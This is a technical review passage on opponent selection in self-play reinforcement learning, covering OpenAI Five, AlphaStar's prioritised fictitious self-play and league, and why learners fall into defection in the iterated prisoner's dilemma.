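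Every method won roughly 85 to 95 per cent of games against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. When the trained agents played each other, the one with the checkpoint buffer did best. McDonald and colleagues would have seen no benefit from the buffer if they had used only the random opponent, as Sullivan and colleagues did in LaserTag. They also trained new agents solely to beat each frozen final agent, and these did not do significantly worse against the buffer agents than against the ordinary PPO agents. The buffer therefore improved play against the rivals in the study, but there was no clear evidence that it made the agent harder to exploit. A trained attacker may miss weaknesses that a better one would find, so this test gives only a lower limit on how exploitable an agent is.

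They also counted how often the agents used a special attack that requires holding a button for 15 steps and then releasing it with a direction. An agent that chooses actions at random has about a 0.001 per cent chance of doing this. One version of ordinary PPO briefly learned the attack and then dropped it, and the agents with a buffer hardly ever used it. Saved checkpoints could have helped to preserve a defence against the attack, but only if the agent had first learned to use the attack itself.

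## How Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents trained against their past versions

An agent that samples its past versions uniformly plays many games against opponents it already beats nearly every time. OpenAI and DeepMind faced this problem on a large scale in 2018 and 2019, when they trained agents for Dota 2 and StarCraft II, respectively. Both companies had their agents play more often against the past versions that were still hard to beat, and researchers continue to reuse their sampling rules.

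### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each try to destroy a building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for the agent. OpenAI Five controlled all five players on its team with copies of one neural network. It trained from June 2018 to April 2019, beat the world champions 2–0, and then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) had the agent play 80 per cent of its training games against its latest parameters and 20 per cent against past versions (ρ = 0.2). They included the past versions to prevent strategy collapse.

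Each of the N past versions has a quality score qᵢ. The training program picks version i with probability

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / (e^(q₁) + … + e^(q_N)),

so a version with a score one point higher gets about 2.7 times as many games. Every 10 iterations, the program adds the current agent to the pool and gives it the highest score already there. If a past version wins a game, its score stays the same. If the current agent wins, the past version's score falls:

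qᵢ ← qᵢ − η/(N·pᵢ), with η = 0.01.

Suppose the pool holds four versions with scores of 0, 0, −1 and −2. They get about 40, 40, 15 and 5 per cent of the games against the pool. The version with a score of −1 is chosen with probability 0.147. If the current agent beats it, its score falls by 0.01/(4 × 0.147) = 0.017 to −1.017, and its share of these games drops from 14.7 to 14.5 per cent.

Dividing by pᵢ makes up for how rarely some versions play. Version i comes up with probability pᵢ, and the current agent beats it with probability wᵢ, so its expected loss per stored game is

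pᵢ · wᵢ · η/(N·pᵢ) = η·wᵢ/N.

A version's score therefore falls at a rate that depends only on how often the current agent beats it. In a pool of 100 versions, the score of a version that always loses falls by 0.0001 per stored game on average, and the score of one that wins half its games falls by 0.00005. If the two scores start level, they are one point apart after 20,000 stored games and five points apart after 100,000, at which point the easier version gets 1/148 as many games as the harder one. OpenAI Five could play this many games quickly because, at its largest, each training step used as much data as almost 150 full-length games.

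When the agent improves quickly, it soon beats all but the newest versions nearly every time, and the older versions' scores drop far behind. When it improves slowly, much older versions still win often, so their scores stay close to the top. Age alone does not lower a version's score, whereas a rule that simply favours recent checkpoints would penalise older versions. Berner and colleagues found that opponents came from a wider range of past versions as early training went on, and interpreted this as a sign that progress had slowed.

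The rule responds slowly to forgetting because scores never rise. Suppose the agent forgets how to beat a version whose score is five points below the top. That version's score stops falling, but the agent plays it more often only as the other versions' scores fall. If the agent beats the top versions half the time, closing the gap takes another 100,000 stored games.

Berner and colleagues ran controlled comparisons of several training settings, including the batch size and the exploration bonus, but they report none for the 80/20 split. They acknowledge they set many details for historical reasons or after preliminary tests. OpenAI Five's success shows that the split can work at this scale, but not that it works better than 90/10 or 50/50.

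In one Dota 2 experiment, OpenAI delayed the delivery of game data to the learning program, and training slowed severely when the data was more than a few versions old. This isn't evidence against training with old opponents, because the old data came from past versions of the learner itself. When the current agent plays a past version, it still chooses its moves with its newest parameters, so the data is fresh however old the opponent is.

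### Prioritised fictitious self-play

In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races, which have different units. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the game. AlphaStar reached the top human league with all three races and ranked above 99.8 per cent of rated players.

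AlphaStar chose most of its past opponents by prioritised fictitious self-play (PFSP). Let x be the agent's estimated win rate against a stored opponent. The chance of meeting that opponent is proportional to a weight f(x), and there are two versions of the weight:

f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the opponents that beat the agent most often, and

f_var(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about its own strength.

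The table shows how these weights would divide the games among four stored opponents, in per cent.

| Weight | Agent wins 99% | Agent wins 80% | Agent wins 50% | Agent wins 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| (1 − x)^½ | 4 | 20 | 32 | 44 |
| 1 − x | 1 | 12 | 30 | 57 |
| (1 − x)² | 0 | 3 | 21 | 76 |
| x(1 − x) | 2 | 34 | 53 | 10 |

AlphaStar used f_hard by default, which can waste games on opponents that are far too strong. In the table, (1 − x)² assigns three quarters of the games to an opponent that the agent beats one time in twenty. Vinyals and colleagues therefore switched to f_var for struggling agents.

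Against a fixed pool, uniform sampling reduces the agent's average loss rate, while sampling in proportion to (1 − x)^p reduces the sum of (1 − xᵢ)^(p+1) over all opponents, because the derivative of each term is proportional to that opponent's sampling weight. With p = 2, each loss rate is cubed, so an opponent that wins 90 per cent of games counts 27 times as much as one that wins 30 per cent. As p grows, the sum increasingly depends on the opponent that beats the agent most often. Vinyals and colleagues wanted this emphasis because a rare but strong counter-strategy hardly changes an average over hundreds of opponents.

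Despite its name, PFSP is not fictitious play, and Robinson's theorem does not cover it. Suppose the pool contains rock, paper and scissors, p is 2, and a tie counts as half a win. An agent that always plays rock then meets paper in 80 per cent of games, rock in 20 per cent, and scissors never. The best reply to this mixture is scissors. If the agent switches to scissors, the new weights make paper the best reply, and switching to paper then makes rock the best reply. The agent therefore cycles as in latest-only play, but in the opposite direction. An agent that learns in small steps, with up-to-date win rates, instead settles on an equal mix of the three moves, because that mix minimises the sum of cubed loss rates.

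Zhang and colleagues describe OpenAI Five's rule as similar to PFSP, but the two rules respond differently to forgetting. PFSP calculates its weights from current win rates, so the agent faces a forgotten opponent again as soon as the estimates show the agent losing to it. AlphaStar's training system played extra evaluation games to keep these estimates current, while OpenAI Five's rule used only the results of ordinary training games.

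### The league and its exploiters

DeepMind trained 12 AlphaStar agents at the same time for 44 days. The program regularly saved frozen copies of them in a shared pool, the league, which grew to almost 900 players. Three of the 12 were main agents, one for each race, and these were the agents that later played against people. Each main agent divided its games as follows:

- 35 per cent against the current main agents
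- 50 per cent against all past players in the league, chosen by PFSP
- 15 per cent, also chosen by PFSP, against past main agents it could no longer beat and past "main exploiters"

If the last group was empty, its 15 per cent of games were played against the current main agents instead. The mixing probability ρ was therefore between 0.5 and 0.65, although many of the stored opponents were not past versions of the agent.

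The other nine agents were exploiters, meant to find weaknesses. In its announcement of the work, DeepMind (2019) compared them to a practice partner who tries to expose a friend's flaws rather than beat every possible opponent.

Three main exploiters trained only against the main agents. An exploiter that won less than 20 per cent of its games could practise against earlier copies of the main agents that were nearer its own level. When an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or ran out of time, the program saved a copy of it in the league. The program then reset the exploiter to its starting network, which had learned from human games, so that it would look for a new weakness.

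Six league exploiters trained against the whole league to find strategies that no player in it could beat. After each save, a league exploiter had a 25 per cent chance of being reset, while the main agents were never reset.

Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles in the league that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among the main agents alone. In each cycle, each of three players beat the next in at least 70 per cent of games. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so a buffer of only their past versions would have contained few opponents that posed a new problem. The main agents may have formed so few cycles because they trained against the league throughout, so the low count doesn't show that StarCraft agents rarely cycle.

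### What the AlphaStar experiments found

Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting, with one map, one race, no exploiters and 10 billion steps of training. They used 11,000 games against a fixed set of test agents to give each agent an Elo rating, where a higher number means more wins. To measure forgetting, they took the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaged it over time.

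| Training opponents | ρ | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against past versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current agent only | 0 | 1,519 | 46 |
| Half current agent, half past by PFSP | 0.5 | 1,540 | 71 |
| Past versions by PFSP | 1 | 1,273 | 70 |
| Past versions, uniform | 1 | 1,143 | 69 |

Training only against the current agent produced a strong player that forgot a lot. Replacing half of those games with PFSP games fixed most of the forgetting without weakening the agent. The rating rose by 21 Elo points, but this gain is too small to mean much, since it corresponds to winning about 51 per cent of games under the paper's rating formula and each method has only one rating. Training only against past versions prevented about as much forgetting but produced much weaker agents. With uniform sampling of past versions, the rating was 397 points below that of the half-and-half mixture, and prioritising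 harder opponents closed 130 points of that gap.

Unlike the sumo experiments, which varied the age of the stored opponents, this one varied their share. It is the closest that either project came to a sweep of ρ, but it tested only three values. The results support mixing current and past opponents, but cannot show whether ρ = 0.2 would have worked as well as 0.5. Vinyals and colleagues also report no test of the 35, 50 and 15 per cent shares in the full system.

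The short runs may also exaggerate the disadvantage of ρ = 1. In the full system, the program saved a copy of each main agent every 2 billion steps. At that interval, a run of 10 billion steps saves only five copies, and even the newest can be up to 2 billion steps behind the current agent. An agent that plays only stored copies would rarely meet an opponent near its own strength. Saving copies more often might have narrowed the gap.

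Adding exploiters improved the agents' strength far more than adding past versions did. The main agents' rating rose from 1,540 to 1,693 with main exploiters, and to 1,824 when league exploiters were added as well. Relative population performance, which compares whole pools of agents, rose from 6 to 35 per cent and then to 62 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from the extra computing power used to train more agents, and some from the choice of test agents. These included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which probably resembled opponents that the agents in the largest league had already faced.

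Past versions can preserve only strategies that the agent has already found, as with the special attack in FootsiesGym. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that knows how to fight with ground units but hasn't yet learned to use air units. Its first attempts with air units make it play worse, and random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of steps needed to use them well.

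To get around this, DeepMind started AlphaStar from a network trained to imitate players in 971,000 human games. During reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was penalised for moving away from human play and sometimes rewarded for following a strategy taken from a human game. In the simplified setting, an agent trained without any human data had an Elo rating of 149, below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. An agent that started from the human-trained network but had no other human guidance reached 1,020, and one with all three kinds of guidance reached 1,540. All of these agents trained against the same half-and-half mixture of current and past opponents, so the mixture did not make up for missing exploration.

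### Later systems with the same rules

*ColosseumRL* (2019), a framework for games with several players, uses the same 80/20 split, giving each opponent an 80 per cent chance of being the latest version and a 20 per cent chance of being one of the other stored versions. It argues that more stored versions "should" make an agent more robust, because the agent has to beat a wider variety of opponents. For the card game Skyjo, *SkyNet* (2026) uses the current version as the opponent 70 per cent of the time and a uniformly sampled past version 30 per cent of the time, also to prevent collapse and cycling.

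*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler kind of league. It draws 75 per cent of opponents from the agent's own checkpoints, favouring recent ones. By the end of training there are about 55 checkpoints. The other opponents come from 20 fixed policies, four of which learned to drive fast laps while ignoring other cars. Unlike AlphaStar's exploiters, the fixed policies do not adapt to the agent's weaknesses.

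In FootsiesGym, the fighting game from July 2026, McDonald and colleagues combined OpenAI Five's 80/20 split with AlphaStar's f_hard weighting, using p = ½. As the table of weights shows, this weighting mildly favors hard opponents but still gives some games to easy ones. A run saves about 40 checkpoints, but the buffer holds only 16. When the buffer is full, the program replaces checkpoints at random so that every version saved so far, old or recent, has an equal chance of being in it.

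McDonald and colleagues chose their settings by a few rounds of trial and error and report no other value for the 80 per cent share. Their agents with a buffer beat those without one but were not clearly harder to exploit. These results compare only ρ = 0.2 with ρ = 0.

A simulation in which net-carrying drones chase another drone gives stronger evidence for PFSP. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses the latest opponent in half of the training episodes and PFSP with (1 − x)² to choose opponents for the other half. Recording only whether the target was caught would be too coarse here, so x is a score that also depends on time. Pursuers score close to 1 for a quick catch, 0.5 for a catch halfway through the episode, and 0 if they crash or the target escapes. They therefore practise more against targets that evade them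 for longer.

The paper compares this mixture with training against only the latest opponent, over 10,000 test episodes for each pairing. When the target had also trained on the mixture, pursuers trained on the mixture caught it in 88.4 per cent of episodes, and latest-only pursuers caught it in 22.5 per cent. The figures against a latest-only target were 93.3 and 50.9 per cent, so the mixture was better even against the type of opponent that latest-only pursuers had trained with. The paper does not compare half with any other share.

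In a skill-discovery method from September 2026, Rho and colleagues favour only the newest checkpoint instead of prioritising opponents by difficulty. They call the newest checkpoint's share of the games p (unrelated to the exponent in PFSP). All opponents are frozen, so ρ is 1 in the strict sense whatever the value of p. Loading a separate opponent for each of 4,096 simultaneous games would take too much memory, so in most of their experiments they divide the games into 10 groups that each share one opponent for 200 updates. With p = 0.6, six groups face the newest checkpoint and four face older ones.

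The paper's text gives p as 0.6 to 0.8 in every experiment, but its list of settings has 0.6 for three games and 0.3 for humanoid boxing. It reports no comparison between values of p. The boxing agent had the best record against its past versions, winning over 80 per cent of games against every earlier checkpoint, but its robot and rules also differed from the others, so the lower p may not have contributed.

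In a social dilemma, rules that favour hard opponents would leave an agent fewer games with partners who reward cooperation. Suppose a tit-for-tat agent in the IPD has three checkpoints in its buffer: a tit-for-tat player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. With the payoffs used earlier, it earns 30 against each of the first two and 9 against the defector, which earns 14. The defector is the hardest opponent whether difficulty is measured by the agent's own reward or by how far it scores below its opponent. PFSP with f_hard would therefore choose the defector most often, which would give the agent practice at retaliating.

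## Why learning gets stuck in defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

If two players meet for only one round of the prisoner's dilemma, no mix of past opponents gives a selfish agent a reason to cooperate. In this game, a checkpoint is just a probability of cooperating. Let m be the average of this probability over all the opponents an agent meets, current and stored. With the payoffs used so far, defecting earns 5m + (1 − m) = 1 + 4m on average, and cooperating earns 3m. Defecting therefore earns 1 + m more points, which is at least 1 for any mix of opponents.

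In this comparison, the mixing probability, buffer capacity and sampling rule can change only m. A more cooperative buffer even makes defecting more attractive. Exploration doesn't help either, because trying both moves more often only gives the agent more evidence that defecting is better.

Evolutionary game theory also predicts defection in a single round, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) points out, but the prediction changes once players can react to each other's earlier moves. Agents need some memory to do this. If neither the agent nor its checkpoints can see the previous round, each can only cooperate at a fixed rate, and the repeated game is the one-round game played many times.

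### How much tit-for-tat is enough

In the repeated game, the choice of opponents can make cooperation pay. The following calculation is an illustration and not a model of a real training run, because it assumes that every opponent follows one of three simple strategies. Let x be the share of games against tit-for-tat, y the share against constant cooperators and z the share against constant defectors. With γ = 0.9, dividing the discounted totals by 10 gives the average reward per round:

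| | Against tit-for-tat (x) | Against always cooperate (y) | Against always defect (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| Always defect | 1.4 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Difference | +1.6 | −2.0 | −0.1 |

Tit-for-tat earns more than constant defection when

1.6x − 2y − 0.1z > 0.

If there are no constant cooperators, z is 1 − x and the condition becomes x > 1/17, or about 6 per cent. The threshold is this low because tit-for-tat loses only one point to a defector over the whole game but gains 16 when it meets another tit-for-tat player.

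Suppose the current agent always defects, so any tit-for-tat opponents must come from the buffer. If they make up a share f of the buffer, then x = ρf, and f must be above 1/(17ρ). The last column shows how this requirement changes if a tenth of the buffer always cooperates.

| ρ | Tit-for-tat needed in the buffer (%) | Needed if 10% are constant cooperators (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 23 |
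| 0.2 | 29 | 41 |
| 0.1 | 59 | 70 |

If ρ is below 1/17, even a buffer full of tit-for-tat players isn't enough.

The sampling rule affects how long the buffer can help. Suppose an agent's first 80 checkpoints always defect, the next 20 play tit-for-tat, and the agent then returns to constant defection. With ρ = 0.5 and full-history sampling, tit-for-tat starts at 20 per cent of the buffer and stays above the 12 per cent threshold for about 70 more saves. With a window of 20, the buffer is all tit-for-tat at first, which pushes the agent much more strongly towards cooperation, but tit-for-tat's share drops below the threshold after 18 saves.

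In both cases, the buffer can supply tit-for-tat opponents only if the agent played tit-for-tat at some point. If the agent goes straight from random play to defection, x is zero whatever the value of ρ. Stored versions that cooperate unconditionally don't help, because they reward defection. A long period of unconditional cooperation therefore fills the buffer with opponents that are easy to exploit.

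The 6 per cent threshold comes from comparing only two strategies, but an agent that can see the previous round can use others. One of them defects in the first round and then cooperates after every outcome except mutual defection. It averages 2.93 per round against tit-for-tat and 1.0 against a constant defector, so in a buffer without constant cooperators it beats constant defection if there is any tit-for-tat. But two copies of it defect in every round, because both defect in the first and neither cooperates after mutual defection. An agent could therefore learn to cooperate with its old versions and still defect against its current self.

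### The missing gradient

Most of the agents in this field learn by following a gradient, changing each parameter slightly in the direction that raises the reward. They can reach a strategy that earns more only if the small changes leading to it also raise the reward.

The five-number policy has one probability of cooperating in the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Against an opponent that always defects, mutual cooperation never happens, and neither does the outcome in which only the agent defects. The agent's probabilities of cooperating after these two outcomes don't affect its reward, so their gradient is exactly zero. Both probabilities would have to rise for the agent to answer cooperation with cooperation.

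The other three numbers do affect the reward. The agent loses a point each time it cooperates with a constant defector, so learning pushes all three towards zero. This trains the agent to respond to defectors but not to cooperators. In self-play, its partner is a copy that also hasn't been trained to respond to cooperators.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a simple condition for cooperation to be worthwhile. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the other player's by a larger amount b. A strategy is defined by p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance after the other player defected. The difference r = p − q measures how strongly a player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for any player who ignores the other's moves.

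If an agent cooperates slightly more often in a long game, its partner's rate of cooperation rises by r times as much, where r is the partner's reciprocity. Each extra cooperation costs c and brings back b·r, so it pays only if

r > c/b.

When the cost of cooperating is half the benefit, cooperation is worthwhile only if the partner is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. An untrained network cooperates about half the time whatever its partner does, so this difference, r, is near zero, and its copies learn to defect from the start of training.

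Wolfe and Plotkin also proved that plain self-play can't recover from this position. If all learners share the same strategy and moderate learning rate, and r is below c/b, then p and q never rise again and r never gets back to c/b. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely long games, but it describes an agent that plays only against its latest version.

In their model, p and q always stay at least 0.001 away from 0 and 1, so every situation comes up occasionally. Against constant defectors, the gradient for p is therefore small but not zero, and q falls 999 times as fast as p. An agent that starts out reciprocal can keep its high p among defectors for a long time, although p cannot grow there.

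Wolfe and Plotkin started a population of 2,500 separate learners with random strategies. When all agents learned at the same rate, they all ended up defecting. When their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, the population ended up close to generous tit-for-tat, which always answers cooperation with cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. The fast learners soon became unforgiving, and most stopped reciprocating. Some slow learners still had a high p when they joined the defectors, among whom p hardly falls. These slow learners later made reciprocity profitable for everyone else.

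A stored checkpoint has a learning rate of zero, so it is like an extremely slow learner and could preserve reciprocity in the same way. But Wolfe and Plotkin did not test a buffer, and their population began with every degree of reciprocity, while one agent's history may contain very little.

With the five-number policy, a tit-for-tat checkpoint adds a gradient toward cooperation. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, so a constant defector ends up in a situation that never occurs against its own copy, where it defected and its opponent cooperated. If it then cooperates in the second round, it loses 1 point in that round, but tit-for-tat cooperates in the third, which gives it 4 more points than before. Discounted to the start of the game, the net gain is −0.9 + 3.24 = 2.34 points.

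Against a constant cooperator, the same situation comes up in every round from the second on, and cooperating in it costs 2 points each time. That adds up to a discounted loss of 18 points. The gradient that pulls the defector towards answering cooperation is therefore proportional to

2.34x − 18y,

and one constant cooperator cancels out more than seven tit-for-tat players. In the comparison of whole strategies, it cancelled out only 1.25. Stored cooperators are thus a much bigger obstacle to an agent that learns in small steps than the 6 per cent calculation suggests.

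### Self-play from a favourable start

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) tested whether plain self-play could find reciprocity under conditions that should have made it easy. Mutual cooperation paid 1 to each player and mutual defection paid 0. A player who defected against a cooperator got w, and the cooperator lost 1.5w. After each round the game had a 5 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted 20 rounds on average.

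The policies could see both players' previous moves, and each game began as if both players had just cooperated. The agents could therefore have played tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which here cooperates only after mutual cooperation. Two grim-trigger players earn about 20 each over a game, while a player who defects against grim trigger gets w once and nothing afterwards. Neither player has a reason to defect unless w is above 20.

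The agents learned by policy gradient, which makes moves more likely if high rewards followed them. They cooperated reliably only when Lerer and Peysakhovich lowered w so far that the game was no longer a dilemma. With w = 0.5, for instance, defecting against a cooperator earns less than cooperating. In the true dilemmas, self-play did not find strategies that maintain cooperation, although people find them in laboratory experiments with comparable payoffs.

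The experiment shows that self-play can fail to find a cooperative equilibrium even when one exists and is easy to represent. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that learning often converges to constant defection from a wider range of starting points than to strategies that maintain cooperation. The experiment had no opponent buffer, so it doesn't show whether one would have helped.

The same agents can learn to cooperate when they train with the right partner. In a grid game about collecting coins, Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish agents against a fixed partner that normally cooperated, but answered defection with a period of punishment long enough to cancel the gain. Against this partner, an agent that always cooperated earned 65 points per game and one that always defected earned 32. The new agents learned to cooperate with it, while agents trained against a partner that always cooperated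 or always defected learned to grab every coin. So the harder problem is to produce a partner that reciprocates, and opponent shaping is one way to do this.

### Random moves and entropy bonuses

In ε-greedy exploration, the simplest form, an agent usually makes the move it considers best but makes the other with probability ε. If two defectors explore this way with ε = 0.01, then in 10,000 rounds they both cooperate once on average, and only one of them cooperates in 198. Cooperating therefore earns an agent an average of 0.03 points in that round, while defecting earns 1.04.

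Exploration fills in the missing situations, since each agent now sometimes sees the other cooperate, but the agent learns to defect in them. The other player cooperated by accident and will almost certainly defect next time, whatever the agent does, so its r is zero. In terms of Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, exploration leaves the sign of the gradient unchanged.

When Wolfe and Plotkin added small random changes to the strategies, a large population with equal learning rates ended up near generous tit-for-tat, but an isolated pair of learners with the same kind of noise still ended in mutual defection. The result for the pair is probably more relevant here, because self-play against the latest version is closer to that setup.

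Random moves are more useful when the opponent's behaviour depends on them. Two copies of the cautious strategy described above earn 10 points each over a game, because neither ever cooperates first. If one cooperates by chance in the first round, the other responds in the second, and the one that cooperated first earns 27 points. A few such accidents are enough for an agent to learn that opening with cooperation earns more points. Similarly, a constant defector can't discover that tit-for-tat rewards cooperation unless it occasionally cooperates with a tit-for-tat checkpoint. So a buffer and exploration can complement each other, provided the buffer contains an opponent that responds to the agent's moves.

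Policy-gradient methods often use an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the probabilities of the available moves spread out. The agent is trained to maximise its expected reward plus β times the entropy. For a single choice in which defecting is worth 1 point more, the probability of cooperating that maximises this sum is 1/(1 + e^(1/β)), which is 12 per cent for β = 0.5, about 2 per cent for β = 0.25 and practically zero for β = 0.01. The bonus therefore has to be large relative to the payoffs to keep an agent trying cooperation, but a bonus that large also keeps the agent defecting at random against cooperators.

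Lerer and Peysakhovich used an entropy bonus of 0.01 in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gets a reward of 1 and the opponent gets −2. Over 18 runs, selfish agents still learned to compete, although both would have done better by gently hitting the ball back and forth. This is weak evidence against entropy bonuses in general, because the network had no memory beyond the last few frames. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that agents can't maintain cooperation in this game without memory of past behaviour, so no amount of exploration would have led these agents to reciprocity.

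### Optimistic starting values and the Pavlov strategy

Starting an agent with expectations that are too high can also make it try cooperation. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that this can take self-play from constant defection to cooperation without a buffer.

A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each situation s and move a, of the total discounted reward that will follow. After each round it updates the estimate for the move it made:

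Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·[reward + γ · (best estimate in the next situation) − Q(s, a)],

where the step size α is small. In this study the situation is the outcome of the previous round, and both copies of the agent choose their moves from the same table. Four policies matter for the proof:

| | After mutual defection | After mutual cooperation | After only one player defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |
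| Lose-shift | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
| Grim trigger | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
| Pavlov | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect |

Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift) repeats its last move if that earned one of the two higher payoffs and switches otherwise. Constant defection, grim trigger and Pavlov are stable, meaning that each is the best policy according to the estimates it produces in self-play. Lose-shift and tit-for-tat are not stable.

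For Pavlov to be stable, the discount factor must satisfy

γ > (temptation − reward)/(reward − punishment),

where the three terms are the payoffs for exploiting a cooperator, for mutual cooperation and for mutual defection. With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 the right-hand side is exactly 1, so Pavlov is never stable in the game used so far. If the temptation is 4 instead, any γ above one half will do.

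Take that second game, with γ = 0.9. Mutual defection forever is worth 10 and mutual cooperation forever is worth 30. Suppose the agent starts as a constant defector. After mutual defection it expects 20 from defecting and 15 from cooperating. After mutual cooperation it expects 28 from defecting and 25 from cooperating. Without any random moves, learning then goes through three stages:

1. Both copies defect. The estimate of 20 falls towards the true value of 10. When it drops below 15, both copies try cooperating.
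2. They have now both cooperated, but their estimates still tell them to defect after mutual cooperation. They alternate between the two outcomes. An agent about to defect in this cycle can expect only about 19.5, so the estimate of 28 falls. When it drops below 25, both copies keep cooperating.
3. The estimate for steady cooperation rises from 25 to 30. No other estimate is higher, so the agent stays with Pavlov.

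The starting values have to be optimistic within limits. In this example, the value of cooperating after mutual defection must start between 10 and about 19.5, and the value of cooperating after mutual cooperation must start between 19.5 and 30. The second value must also exceed the starting value of defecting after mutual defection. If the first value starts below 10, the agent never tries cooperation.

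The two copies read the same table and always face mirror images of the same situation, so without random moves they always do the same thing. Neither ever gets the temptation payoff for defecting while the other cooperates. The agent is effectively choosing between 3 points for both and 1 point for both, so it no longer faces a dilemma.

An opponent from a buffer would break this symmetry, because a checkpoint uses an older table and can make a different move, so the proof covers only ρ = 0. Bertrand and colleagues say the main limitation of their analysis is that it assumes self-play, but they cite simulations in which two separate learners still played mostly Pavlov.

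They extended the proof to ε-greedy exploration. If ε and the step size α are small enough, the agent reaches Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. This doesn't guarantee steady cooperation, because two lose-shift players defect in every other round. In simulations with γ = 0.6, they ran each combination of ε and α 100 times for 2,000 rounds. Smaller values made cooperation more likely, and no run with ε = 0.2 reached cooperation.

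Nobody can set a neural network's starting estimates by hand, so Bertrand and colleagues trained a deep Q-network against a random opponent for 500 iterations before self-play. It learned to defect, as a naive learner does against untrained checkpoints, but its estimates were based on a partner who cooperates half the time. If defecting earns 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, for example, a defector averages 2.5 points per round against such a partner and only 1 against its own copy. The lower payoffs in self-play then reduce the estimates for defection. As the exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01, the networks moved from constant defection to Pavlov, which they reached after about 6,000 iterations.

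Optimism works through stored estimates of the value of each move. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of moves directly, so they have no obvious equivalent. Bertrand and colleagues left these methods to future work. They proved that self-play doesn't always end in defection, but their proof can't be assumed to hold for PPO or for the policy gradients that Lerer and Peysakhovich used.

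A buffer of Pavlov checkpoints would also be less useful than one of tit-for-tat, because Pavlov cooperates in every other round against a constant defector. With the original payoffs and γ = 0.9, the defector averages 3.1 points per round, slightly more than the 3 points from mutual cooperation. With a temptation of 4, the defector averages 2.6, so cooperation is better.

### Mutation

Biologists and economists have studied a different kind of exploration, in which a strategy changes completely in one step. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) models a finite population in which each member always defects, always cooperates or plays tit-for-tat. Successful strategies spread, and mutation occasionally switches a member from one strategy to another.

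The population moves from constant defection to tit-for-tat, then to constant cooperation and back to defection, even though defection is the only one of the three where any switch lowers a player's payoff. A few tit-for-tat players can spread among defectors because they lose little to defectors and gain a lot from one another. Once everyone cooperates, constant cooperators do just as well as tit-for-tat players and can become common by chance. Defectors then exploit them. Over the long run, the population can spend almost all of its time at tit-for-tat.

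If a single agent went through the same cycle, a full-history buffer would hold each strategy in proportion to the time the agent spent on it, and tit-for-tat could easily exceed the thresholds above. But Lerer and Peysakhovich argue that the evolutionary argument doesn't carry over to learners. A mutant plays complete tit-for-tat from the start and can meet other mutants, whereas a gradient learner changes a little at a time and tests each change against a partner that still defects.

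Even in evolution, whether cooperation emerges depends on whether a single mutation can produce tit-for-tat. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the usual assumption that every mutation is equally likely. With other plausible patterns of mutation, populations became less cooperative. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, reciprocity never arose by itself in the populations of simulated robots, most of which defected. When the experimenters added about one reciprocating robot per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 simulations and led to fairly high levels of helping.

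The robots show the same asymmetry as the threshold calculation. Once reciprocity is present, a small, steady supply of reciprocal opponents can sustain it, but selfish adaptation may never produce it. An opponent buffer can provide that supply only after something else has produced the first reciprocal checkpoint.

In *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010) evolved strategies made up of sets of probabilities, much like the five-number policy. Whether the populations ended up cooperating or defecting depended on the mutation rate, how quickly new players replaced old ones and how much the players remembered.

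### When noise breaks reciprocity

Random moves help an agent find out how others respond, but they also make its own responses less reliable. Two tit-for-tat players don't recover from an accidental defection by themselves, but two Pavlov players do:

| | Round of the mistake | Next round | Round after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two tit-for-tat players | Defect, cooperate | Cooperate, defect | Defect, cooperate |
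| Two Pavlov players | Defect, cooperate | Defect, defect | Cooperate, cooperate |

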